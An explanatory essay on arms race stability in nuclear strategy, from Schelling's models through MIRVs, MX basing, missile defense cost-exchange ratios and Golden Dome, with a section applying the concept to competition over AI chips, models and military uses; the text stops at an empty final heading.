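# Arms Race Stability and Its Application to AI

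## What arms race stability means and where the idea came from

Arms race stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to expand or improve their arms in response to each other. American strategists developed the idea around 1960, as the United States and the Soviet Union were beginning to deploy long-range nuclear missiles, and arms control specialists have used it ever since. They usually discuss it alongside crisis stability, a condition in which neither side has much incentive to strike first in a crisis. Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means the two together.

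A country that keeps all its nuclear bombers on a few open airfields could lose them to a surprise attack within an hour. In peacetime, its government has a reason to order more bombers, or missiles that it can hide, and has years to do so. In a crisis, the same government may conclude that it must use its bombers immediately or lose them, which gives it a reason to strike first. Poor protection produces both incentives here, and the nuclear policy analyst James Acton, in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), regards them as one phenomenon on different timescales. But a state may also want more missiles for reasons other than fear of attack, and definitions of arms race stability differ over whether to include such motives.

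### From surprise attack to arms races

The idea grew out of worry about accidental war. By October 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its nuclear bombers on fifteen-minute alert, as the historian Benjamin Wilson recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019). Under a procedure known as "fail-safe", crews would take off on an early and possibly false warning, fly to a set point, and go on to their targets only if they received a special order. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that an American fleet launched in error could meet an alerted Soviet fleet over the Arctic, and each would naturally conclude that the other side had started a war.

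Thomas Schelling, an economist then on sabbatical from Yale, modeled the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). His model has two rational players. Each fears an attack, knows that the other fears one too, and knows that this fear is a motive for going first. Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as these fears compounded, which he called a "multiplier" effect.

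The term "stability" came from macroeconomics. Schelling had spent the 1940s building Keynesian models of national income, and Wilson shows that the 1958 paper reuses their methods for working out whether a system settles down after a shock. Schelling's players adjusted their readiness to attack and built no weapons, but the same reasoning applies to an arms race. If each side builds five missiles for every ten the other adds, an initial ten lead to five more, those five lead to two or three, and the buildup stops after the two sides have added about twenty in total. In general, if one side starts by adding *n* missiles and each response is *k* times the size of the previous addition, the total is *n*/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below one. If each side instead builds twelve for every ten, each response is larger than the one before and the buildup never ends.

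Wilson also points out that Schelling chose stability from a set of familiar tools, and that others then attached it to proposals for protecting bombers that were already years old. One of them was Albert Wohlstetter, whose essay for the think tank RAND, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that the nuclear balance was precarious and that deterrence would take sustained effort. Only later did strategists come to treat stability as something the logic of nuclear deterrence dictates. This history doesn't make the idea wrong, but it may help explain why people with opposed policies could all call their own stabilizing.

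Arms races entered the discussion more directly in 1960, when *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published a special issue on *Arms Control*. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote in the foreword that each superpower was in an arms race with itself. He expected that neither would lag behind the other for long in any new weapon, so each advance forced the country that made it to work harder for the same security.

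In his own essay in the issue, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling criticized the habit of talking about "levels" of arms, as though an arms race simply raised them and arms control lowered them. He thought it an open question whether enemies should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. The answer depended on what the weapons were good for. A missile submarine that is hard to find adds to its owner's second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Very accurate missiles are better suited to counterforce, which means attacks on the other side's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A rival can tolerate the submarine more easily because, unlike the accurate missiles, it doesn't put the rival's ability to retaliate at risk.

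On this view, a competition can be stable even when the arsenals are large. Schelling supposed that each side felt reasonably secure as long as the other never had twice as many missiles. Then 300 missiles against 500 is stable, because neither side has to build more, and so is 3,000 against 5,000. Both sides must know the count, because a side that can only guess may feel that it has to build without limit. Races might even be fiercer when arsenals are small. If each side has ten missiles, one side can double its relative strength by secretly building ten more, but if each has 3,000, it would have to build another 3,000. Schelling suspected that only the size of the existing arsenals could explain why Americans took the first Soviet satellite so calmly. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he remarked that attention to surprise attack could produce "a downright reversal" of the usual disarmament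 answer to how many missiles a treaty should allow.

Stability may also be expensive, because forces that can wait out a crisis need protection and reliable communications. Schelling warned that arms control of this kind might cost more than it saved. There is also nothing just about stability. The essay likens two opposing retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, in which the hostages are the civilian populations. It accepts the uncomfortable result that weapons able to kill civilians but useless against missiles "acquire virtue".

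Schelling then wrote a book with Morton Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which became the standard early statement. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes its premise that even potential enemies share an interest in how they arrange their forces. Schelling and Halperin thought the main danger was the "enormous advantage" of striking first once nuclear war looked inevitable, because it pushed each side to be ready either to strike first or to strike back very quickly. They wanted agreements that favored weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack, for instance by limiting the accuracy of missiles or by banning defenses that could stop a retaliatory strike already weakened by the first attack. Such agreements could also slow the arms race by ruling out technical advances that threatened the other side's ability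 to retaliate. According to James Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of superpower arms talks, Schelling and Halperin laid out both crisis stability and arms race stability without using those exact terms.

### Three definitions

Later writers supplied the terms and disagreed about their scope. According to Acton, Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the talks on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, observed that people use "strategic stability" in three ways. Some mean peaceful and harmonious relations in general, and some mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers. In the narrowest usage, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. The absence of incentives to build up is arms race stability, and Warner's wording includes all such incentives,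 whatever their cause.

Acton defines arms race stability more narrowly, as the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The fear counts even if it is mistaken. The definition excludes pride, lobbying by arms makers and a wish for superiority. Acton does not deny that these motives drive buildups, but leaves them out because different motives call for different remedies. Safer bases and better early warning can reassure a government that fears a disarming strike, but they will do little for one that relies on nuclear weapons because its neighbor has a much larger army.

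A state that builds weapons because it feels vulnerable may look aggressive to its rival, which then feels vulnerable too. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe.

The third definition comes from the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress. After President Ronald Reagan called in 1983 for defenses that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight, two congressional committees wanted to know how such defenses would affect relations with the Soviet Union. In *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), the agency wrote that a deployment may be destabilizing if it is likely to draw a response that is likely to lead the first side to deploy even more. In the agency's example, the Soviet Union might fear that US missile defenses would stop its retaliation, and add missiles to compensate. The United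 States might then interpret the extra missiles as preparations to strike first, and add both missiles and defenses of its own.

The Office of Technology Assessment's definition judges a single act by its consequences, whereas Warner and Acton describe the motives of both sides. This makes the definition easier for outsiders to apply, because they can sometimes see one purchase follow another but often cannot determine motives. Acton, for example, thinks that worry about the survival of its forces may be an important factor in China's buildup, but adds that nobody can say for certain how it weighs against bureaucratic interests in Beijing. However, the definition also counts a move as destabilizing when the race it starts ends almost immediately. In the exchange that opened with ten missiles and died out at about twenty, the side that moved first ends up with thirteen, and its first move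 still counts as destabilizing. Elsewhere, the agency did allow for competitions that wind down by themselves.

Governments have used the term less carefully. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them, by Acton's count. Much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and concludes that the classic theory does not directly apply to relations with a stronger United States. Self-interest can also affect what governments call destabilizing. Cameron argues that in the 1980s arms talks, American officials called large Soviet land-based missiles destabilizing while playing down their own increasingly accurate weapons.

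### The definitions on three cases

Three cases show how much the choice of definition matters: a buildup for prestige, a pair of large arsenals that have stopped growing, and a race that one side expects to win.

| Case | Stable if there is no incentive to build | Stable if no side builds from fear of a first strike | Stable if a deployment sets off no chain of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildup for prestige | Unstable | Stable, until it frightens the rival | Depends on the rival's reply |
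| Two large arsenals, no longer growing | Stable, unless only money or a treaty holds them down | Stable if both can survive an attack | Stable if one more weapon would draw no chain of replies |
| Race that one side expects to win | Unstable | Depends on what the loser fears | Unstable if the loser keeps replying |

A government might order a new missile mainly to show it off at a parade. This is unstable by Warner's definition, which requires only an incentive to build, but not yet by Acton's, because nobody is building out of fear. A neighboring country, however, can't tell from the missile whether it was bought for show or for war. If the neighbor begins to worry about a first strike and orders missiles of its own, the two countries are in a security dilemma, and the competition is unstable by Acton's definition as well.

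Arsenals that have stopped growing can be stable under all three definitions, even at thousands of warheads each. But Warner's and Acton's definitions are about incentives, so a halt in building isn't enough to meet them. A country may have stopped only because it ran out of money or because a treaty holds it back, and still be desperate to build. In the second case, its restraint could end with the treaty. A useful test is whether each side could ignore a hundred new missiles on the other side, knowing that enough of its own forces would survive an attack. If so, the standstill is probably stable.

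Stability may not be worth having for a side that expects to win the race. The Office of Technology Assessment said that a destabilized competition "might not necessarily be a bad thing" for American security. The United States might see an advantage in starting a race it was sure to "win" at acceptable cost. Superior technology might give it a lasting edge at every level of fighting, and might also force the Soviet Union to spend so much that its conventional forces suffered. A race in defenses alone might even stabilize itself, if each side became safe enough to stop.

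The agency also described a second possibility, in which the country spent billions and ended up in the same position or a worse one, with new weapons on both sides that made a crisis more dangerous. Much therefore depends on what it takes to be "sure" of winning. A leader would need to know that the rival could not keep up and that it would accept defeat while it still had other options. Whether the rival can keep up depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side adds. Even a leader who is sure of both can be wrong, since rival governments can each be sure of winning the same race.

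The leader in such a race may be acting from ambition, which Acton's definition excludes. But if losing would leave the follower's forces unable to survive an attack, the follower's reasons for building fall within the definition. So one side can start a race without any fear and still make the relationship unstable by giving the other side something to fear.

### How the vocabulary reached AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed heavily from this tradition. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or strategy for lessons about governing AI. Many of them concern systems that do not yet exist, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields. Writers compare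 these systems to nuclear weapons because a state that reached either one well before its rivals might gain a large strategic advantage.

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons can point out that AI consists largely of software, is developed mostly by private companies, and changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the literature does not need the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can use theories of deterrence, stability and arms control to describe competition, including how competition over AI differs from nuclear competition. Some authors have adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, to AI. Others have combined the security dilemma with economists' models of patent races. A failed analogy can still show which nuclear arrangements would not work for AI.

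Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that the phrase "arms race" does not fit AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy, like electricity. Many prefer "technology race" and keep "arms race" for military applications of AI. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem that the older term describes, because two governments can drive each other to build faster whether or not they are building a weapon.

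Their buildup has several parts. The most tangible is computing power, meaning advanced chips and the data centers that house them. Several papers in Hatz's review compare chips to the uranium and plutonium in bombs, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments something to control. The second part is the models that developers train on those chips. These have no close nuclear parallel, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. The third is military use of the models in weapons, intelligence or planning. A country can expand one part without the others, at least for a time, and a rival may find it hard to tell a commercial project from a military one.

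Warner's definition fits AI poorly. Companies buy chips because they expect to make money, so they have an incentive to build even when no government is thinking about a rival, and the competition would count as unstable for as long as AI was profitable. Acton's version needs a substitute for the fear of a nuclear first strike, such as the fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first and use it to disarm or coerce everyone else. The chain of replies in the Office of Technology Assessment's version needs the least change. One can ask whether a new American model or data center leads China to build more than it otherwise would, and whether the United States then does the same. A data center that a government pays for because its rival has just opened a bigger one is part of a race, while one that a company would have built anyway is ordinary growth.

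## How arms race stability and crisis stability can conflict

A government that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack can respond in several ways, which Acton sorts by how long they take. Within minutes or hours, it can fire first. Within hours or days, it can put its forces on alert, as China's defense minister, Lin Biao, did in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet nuclear attack during a border crisis. Within months, it can move existing weapons to better positions. Over several years, it can build more weapons or design new ones that are harder to hit.

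Protecting a state's nuclear forces often removes both its reason to shoot first and its reason to build more weapons, since fear for those forces can drive both. But a remedy on one timescale can cause trouble on another. In early 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. Acton thinks this was part of why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. The deployment was a quick way to improve a weak position, but it led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Alerts carry a similar risk. Sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons makes them harder to destroy, but it also makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely, and the other side may mistake it for preparation to attack.

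### How multiple warheads reward the side that strikes first

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos (underground launchers) and no other nuclear weapons. A warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile inside. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that aims at every enemy silo uses all 100 of its missiles and destroys about 80. The attacker then has none left, while the victim has about 20, so the attack leaves the attacker worse off than its victim.

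If each missile instead carries three warheads that can fly to different targets, the attacker needs only 34 missiles to cover all 100 silos. It again destroys about 80 missiles, but it keeps 66 to the defender's 20, or 198 warheads to 60. Neither silo strength nor warhead accuracy has changed. In general, if each missile carries *m* warheads and each warhead destroys a silo with probability *p*, a missile destroys *mp* enemy missiles on average, as long as the attacker sends one warhead to each silo. Striking first improves the attacker's relative position whenever *mp* is greater than one. Here *mp* rises from 0.8 to 2.4.

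Since either side could be the attacker, each has a motive to strike first in a crisis and knows that the other does too. In peacetime, the same arithmetic gives both a reason to build more missiles. A government that wanted 50 missiles to survive such an attack, instead of 20, would need 250 silos. But if it filled the new silos with three-warhead missiles, it would have 750 warheads, enough to aim seven at each of its rival's silos. The rival would then have a much stronger reason to build.

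Reducing each missile to a single warhead helps with both problems. Art Hobson compared ways of basing American and Soviet land-based missiles and concluded that the two countries could quickly improve stability by putting single-warhead missiles in their existing silos. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government advocated the same change for its own land-based missiles.

The example leaves out submarines, bombers, and the damage 60 surviving warheads could do to the attacker's cities. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that leaders who expect any all-out war to end in mutual devastation have very little incentive to strike first. The missile count matters to leaders who care which side has more warheads left afterward. Jervis thought that even they would feel little temptation to strike first in calm times, but that the temptation could become dangerous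 once war seemed likely.

### The launcher freeze of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, and the Interim Agreement, which limited offensive missiles for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Interim Agreement held the United States to its existing 1,054 silos for long-range missiles and the Soviet Union to its existing 1,618. It also capped launch tubes on missile submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

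The agreement did not limit warheads. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, an American briefing note from the same month, estimated that multiple warheads would increase the number on Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, from about 1,100 to about 2,100. This would require no more launchers, and according to the note the United States had no plans to build more on land.

In terms of the example, the two governments fixed the number of silos at 100 but left each other free to increase the warheads on each missile from one to three. This stopped the most visible part of the race but let a first strike become more attractive. The freeze also meant that a country that feared for its silos could no longer build more of them to give an attacker more targets. It could still replace some older land-based missiles with missiles on submarines, which were much harder to find.

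Historians disagree about why the negotiators left multiple warheads out. The reference article *SALT Treaties* points to timing. The talks were due to open in the fall of 1968 but began a year later, and in the meantime the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years before the Soviet Union did. Cameron cites more recent scholars who think Washington wanted to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers without limiting its own advantage in technology. The briefing note fits this explanation, since it describes the coming warheads as an American strength that the freeze would help preserve.

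The strength did not last. By 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment reported, the Pentagon estimated that part of the Soviet SS-18 force alone could destroy more than 80 percent of American silos. Outside analysts disputed such figures because nobody had tried to coordinate an attack on that scale. But worry about the silos had already led the United States to look for somewhere else to put its next missile.

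### Hiding the MX missile

That missile was the MX. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* describes the plan that President Jimmy Carter finally approved. The United States would have hidden 200 of the missiles among some 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest, moving them around so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters were occupied. To be sure of aiming at every missile, the Soviet Union would have had to target every shelter, with at least 23 warheads per missile. At the odds in the earlier example, 4,600 warheads would destroy about 160 missiles. That is a very poor exchange for the attacker, so the shelters would have made a first strike much less tempting.

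The shelters would also have made the missiles much harder to count. Silos take a long time to build and satellites can see the work, so counting silos gives a good idea of how many missiles a country has. Most shelters would be empty, so counting them wouldn't show how many missiles there were. According to the arms control chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), if the Soviet Union built shelters too, it would already have the crews, transporters and maintenance sites for a larger force. It could then hide extra missiles in the empty shelters, or keep them in storage and move them in quickly to break out of a future treaty.

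American negotiators had made a similar objection to mobile missiles in 1972. According to an account of the talks published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), they wanted to ban the missiles because limits on them would be hard to verify. The Soviet side refused because neither country had any. By the end of the decade, the United States itself was planning to deploy mobile missiles.

The shelters could also have started an arms race that was hard to stop. The agency argued in its chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* that the United States would have to keep building until it had more shelters than the Soviet Union had warheads to aim at them. The Soviet Union would have "a strong incentive" to add warheads, and might find it hard to stop until it saw clear evidence that shelter construction had ended. Congress's auditors at GAO warned in 1981 that, without a treaty,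 the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralize the system. The United States could then add missiles, shelters or defenses, but at considerable cost. American planners would therefore highly value a limit on Soviet warheads, and Soviet negotiators could demand concessions in return.

Whether this counts as arms race instability depends on the definition. Soviet planners might have added warheads only to keep the ability to destroy the MX, without fearing that the United States would strike first. Acton would not count such a buildup, but it clearly fits the agency's later definition. The two kinds of stability therefore conflict more sharply under that definition.

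The agency found similar problems with some other ways of basing the MX. Missile ships would need distinctive features so that the Soviet Union could count them, but the same features would help the Soviet navy find and follow them. Aircraft could escape an attack by taking off together, but in a crisis this might look like the start of an American attack. Small submarines posed less of a problem because the Soviet Union could count them by existing methods but would still have trouble finding them at sea.

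President Ronald Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981. By 1985 the United States intended to put the MX in existing Minuteman silos. The silos were easy to count, but the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that using them would do much to reduce the Soviet ability to destroy American land-based missiles in a first strike.

### Defenses that are only partly effective

Missile defenses can improve crisis stability while weakening arms race stability, even if nobody knows how well they work. The Office of Technology Assessment called this "a degree of paradox" in its 1985 study of missile defenses. An attacker that can't tell how many of its warheads will get through is less likely to gamble on a first strike. But each side also can't tell how much of its retaliation would get through, so it has a reason to add missiles, defenses and decoys. Long development times add to the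 buildup, because each side prepares for the largest force the other might have by the time its own new weapons are ready.

A defense that protects only missile silos should improve crisis stability, because it helps the forces that would retaliate survive an attack. The agency warned, however, that the other side might see it as the beginning of a much wider defense and start adding warheads early. To avoid this, the United States would have to design the system so that nobody could mistake its purpose.

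Defending cities while leaving the silos exposed is worse. In the earlier example, two rivals have 100 three-warhead missiles each. If each side can also shoot down 60 warheads aimed at its cities, 240 get through when the other side fires all 300 at them. But a side that has already suffered a first strike has only 20 missiles left, with 60 warheads, and the defense can stop them all. The interceptors could therefore save a side's cities if it attacks first, but they are of little use if it waits to be attacked.

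The interceptors also give both sides a reason to build more weapons. Before the interceptors existed, the victim of a first strike could still land 60 warheads on the attacker's cities. To land 60 now, it would need 120 surviving warheads, and therefore 200 missiles instead of 100. Its rival would then face twice as many warheads as before, which would give it a reason to add missiles, interceptors or both.

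The agency worried most about a defense that could protect either most of a country's land-based missiles or many of its cities, but not both. If both sides had one, each might have a chance of surviving a war only if it struck first. Stronger defenses would be safer. If each side could reliably protect most of its missiles but many of its cities remained exposed, an attacker would gain little and could still expect terrible retaliation. If the defenses were nearly perfect, neither side would have much reason to attack.

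So a world without defenses and a world with very strong ones could both be fairly stable, but moving from one to the other might involve a "very unstable" stage. The agency expected that this stage could last many years, long enough for a serious crisis to occur. An agreement on how fast to add defenses and remove missiles could reduce the danger, but in 1985 nobody had worked out the details. The agency also declined to say whether any given level of defense would make a crisis more or less dangerous overall. It said that even a proper analysis, with many hundreds of computer runs, could not settle the question.

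The table places one example in each combination of effects.

| | Slows the buildup | Encourages the buildup |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes a first strike less tempting** | Submarines that the other side can count but not find | MX missiles hidden among 4,600 shelters |
| **Makes a first strike more tempting** | A freeze on launchers that allows more warheads on each missile | City defenses that can stop only a weakened retaliation |

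Two of these placements need qualification. Submarines belong in the first cell only while their missiles are too inaccurate to threaten silos, which Acton says was true until the last years of the Cold War. The launcher freeze slowed one part of the buildup, but the race in warheads continued.

### Wars that begin for other reasons

Jervis objected in 1991 that the focus on vulnerable weapons was "excessively mechanistic". He thought states go to war mainly over political conflicts, such as rival claims to territory or a wish to dominate. He found it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one that both sides would have called off as soon as it began if they could have returned to the situation before it. Arms controllers never worried that the United States could destroy Britain's nuclear forces, because the two countries had no serious quarrel. If relations are bad enough, states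 can go to war even when none of their missiles are vulnerable.

Jervis also thought arms controllers had neglected preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its position to get worse. The usual analysis compares the results of striking first and striking second, but leaves out how much a government values continued peace. Suppose a government rates being struck first at −100, striking first at −80 and continued peace at 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side will attack, waiting is worth −100*q*, so striking first is better only if *q* is above 80 percent.

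If the government instead expects to lose ground every year and rates continued peace at −50, waiting is worth −100*q* − 50(1 − *q*), and the threshold falls to 60 percent. If it rates peace at −80, any chance of being attacked makes striking first better than waiting. The advantage of striking first is the same in all three cases, so the standard comparison would not distinguish them.

A government can become this pessimistic because it is losing an arms race. Jervis noted that one side's misguided military policy can help convince the other that its future is bleak unless it fights. An arms race can therefore lead to war without making anyone's weapons more vulnerable. Similarly, a state that is falling behind in AI might consider sabotaging the leader's projects while it still can.

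Answering other critics in 2013, Acton agreed that political conflict is the main cause of war. He cited Jervis, who had acknowledged that arms controllers never expected unstable forces to cause a war without such a conflict. For Acton, the concept covers an important part of deterrence, but not all of it. If relations break down for any reason, it is much better that neither side feels pressure to use nuclear weapons out of fear that the other is about to.

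This is a good defense of crisis stability, since a danger can be worth reducing even if it is not the main one. It is less helpful with preventive war, because a state may be confident that its forces would survive and still believe it must fight now, before its rival becomes too strong. That relationship would be stable under Acton's definition.

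## When building more stops paying

An arms buildup can end without a war or a treaty if more weapons stop being worth their cost. They may stop being worth it because the other side can cancel each new weapon for less than it costs to build, or because a state already has enough for its purposes and can ignore what its rival adds. During the Cold War, arguments about both possibilities often centered on missile defense.

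### Nitze's test for missile defenses

By early 1985 the Reagan administration was asking the Soviet Union for deep cuts in nuclear missiles while funding research on defenses that might lead the Soviets to build more. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote privately that there were "various fancy theories" about how the two fit together, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

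Paul Nitze, the president's adviser on arms control, called for a gradual shift from missiles to defenses in a speech in Philadelphia that February, but only if the defenses met two conditions, which the biography *America's Cold Warrior* calls the "Nitze Criteria". They had to be survivable, so that an enemy couldn't destroy them first and then attack. They also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defenses had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to add missiles. Nitze warned that a defense that failed this test could encourage a proliferation of new weapons to overcome it.

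Suppose a new warhead costs $10 million and stopping it costs the other side $30 million. The cost-exchange ratio is then 3, meaning the defender must spend $3 to cancel each $1 the attacker spends, so the attacker has a reason to build more warheads. If stopping a warhead costs only $6 million, the ratio is 0.6, and adding warheads is futile because the defender can cancel them for less than they cost to build.

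A defense can be very expensive overall and still be cost-effective at the margin. Suppose the radars and computers for the cheaper defense cost $50 billion before the defender buys any interceptors. Against 1,000 warheads, the whole system costs $56 billion, or $56 million per warhead. But the next warhead costs the attacker $10 million, and countering it costs the defender only $6 million, so the attacker gains nothing by adding it.

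The ratio also depends on whether the attacker adds warheads or decoys. If it can build a decoy for $500,000 that the defense can't distinguish from a warhead, each decoy uses up $6 million worth of interceptors, and the ratio rises from 0.6 to 12. The calculation should also include survivability, because an attacker that can destroy a $500 million satellite with a $20 million missile may not need decoys.

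Supporters of Reagan's program thought the cost comparison was shifting in their favor. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) pointed out that the cost of a basic computing unit had fallen from about $10 in the late 1950s to two thousandths of a cent. It argued that defenses would benefit more than missiles because they depended heavily on computing and communications, while missiles were already nearly as accurate as they could be. The Soviet Union could design missiles that burned out faster, leaving the defense less time to hit them, but each missile would carry fewer warheads, and the Soviets would need an almost entirely new force.

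### Building at a loss

The Office of Technology Assessment listed the possible Soviet responses roughly in order of how destabilizing they would be. The best was a negotiated shift, in which both sides cut missiles while adding defenses. This wouldn't require a favorable cost-exchange ratio, because each side's defenses would face fewer missiles. The Soviet Union might also build its own defenses without an agreement and accept that its missiles would be less effective, since American missiles would be too.

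The Soviet Union might instead try to keep its missiles effective against an American missile defense by adding decoys, building weapons to attack the defense, or deploying more missiles. It could also go around the defense with bombers and cruise missiles, which might lead the United States to build air defenses as well. A Soviet buildup of both missiles and defenses would be the worst case, because each government would then have to guess how its own missiles would fare against the other's defenses, now and several years ahead.

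Soviet officials had said openly that they would preserve their ability to attack, and their country had the factories to try. Pentagon figures in the study show that the Soviet Union produced 100 intercontinental missiles in 1984, while NATO produced none.

A ratio of 0.6 ought to discourage such a buildup, but the agency warned that it might not. A government may decide that some ability to retaliate is worth having even at a loss. If the United States matched Soviet spending, fewer Soviet warheads would eventually get through. Until then, the extra Soviet missiles could keep the race going.

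The two sides may also not know the ratio. If American analysts put it at 0.6 and Soviet analysts put it at 1.5, each government thinks the other is wasting its money, and both keep building. The agency expected that an ambiguous ratio could lead to many expensive rounds before the futility became obvious. A favorable ratio can therefore stop a race only once both governments believe it, which may not happen until they have built the weapons.

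### The ABM Treaty

In the late 1960s missile defenses did badly on this test because an attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, especially once one missile could carry several warheads. Early Soviet work on missile defense had already helped persuade the United States to deploy these multiple-warhead missiles.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses, and a 1974 protocol limited each side to one defensive site. Each government gave up a defense the other could have overwhelmed, and in return avoided paying for it and facing the extra missiles the other would have built in response. Nitze's criteria were later meant to prevent the same kind of buildup by comparing the cost of adding defenses with the cost of overwhelming them.

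According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Reagan's supporters complained mainly that the treaty had led to no significant Soviet restraint in missiles. This is a fair objection to anyone who expected the treaty to end the buildup. But a ban on defenses removes only one reason to add missiles. A government that wants to threaten the other side's silos, for example, still has a reason to build more missiles after signing.

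The United States left the treaty in 2002. The political scientist James Fearon argues that Russian worries about the withdrawal and American missile defenses appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a set of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If he is right, Russia chose to go around the defense, one of the responses on the 1985 list.

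### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defense, now called Golden Dome. The plan includes interceptors in space that would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while their engines are still burning. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities Trump had asked for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

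More than 60 percent of this would pay for the space interceptors. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* sets out the calculation. An interceptor has only three to five minutes to reach a rising missile, so it must orbit low, and in a low orbit it can't stay above one place. CBO assumed that hitting ten missiles launched together would require 7,800 satellites. Taking two shots at each missile requires 20 satellites in range at any moment, or about one in 390. Drag from the upper atmosphere would bring each satellite down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

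If the constellation has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles, stopping an eleventh missile would take 780 more satellites, which would cost about $17 billion at CBO's average of $22 million each. Replacing them as they fall out of orbit would raise the cost over 20 years to roughly $74 billion. No country pays anything close to that for a missile. Cheap launches don't solve the problem, because CBO already assumed a launch price well below today's, and launches still made up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer.

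Faster missiles would make the ratio worse. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report which found that stopping a single newer solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors. The Heritage Foundation had expected such missiles to be too expensive to be a good Soviet response.

The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, rejects these estimates. He told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an old system and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Guetlein still expects to stay within $185 billion, and that his office first briefed CBO in late September, months after the estimate came out. CBO had to price an imagined system because the Pentagon has not published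 its design. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

A rough figure is enough for this test, though. Even if the space interceptors cost a sixth of what CBO assumed, stopping one more missile would still cost nearly $3 billion. Defense One (2026) reports that Guetlein himself has conceded they may be too expensive to build. Without them, Golden Dome would rely more on interceptors on land and at sea, which last much longer and might be more cost-effective.

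CBO thought that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the missiles they already have, but both governments still object to Golden Dome. In a joint statement published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in May 2025, they called it "deeply destabilizing" and complained that the United States refused to accept that offensive and defensive arms are inseparable. A year later, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* in The Standard reports, they called it an "obvious threat to strategic stability". By then New START had expired without a replacement, so no treaty limited how Russia could respond.

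Russia and China's complaint makes sense even if the shield would fail today. Trump's stated aim is to stop their missiles, and their planners have to allow for a version that works better in 15 years. When Senator Jeff Merkley asked CBO how likely an arms race was, it replied that the consequences were unclear because they depended on what rivals believed the system could do. It added that Russia and China might enlarge their arsenals to make sure some missiles could still get through.

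The joint statements so far are evidence of what the two governments want others to think, not of what they will build. China's nuclear buildup also began years before Golden Dome, so it will be hard to tell how much of any further growth is a response to it. American officials also describe Golden Dome as a response. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, defended it by pointing to Chinese investment in hypersonic weapons and threats from space.

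### When a state has enough

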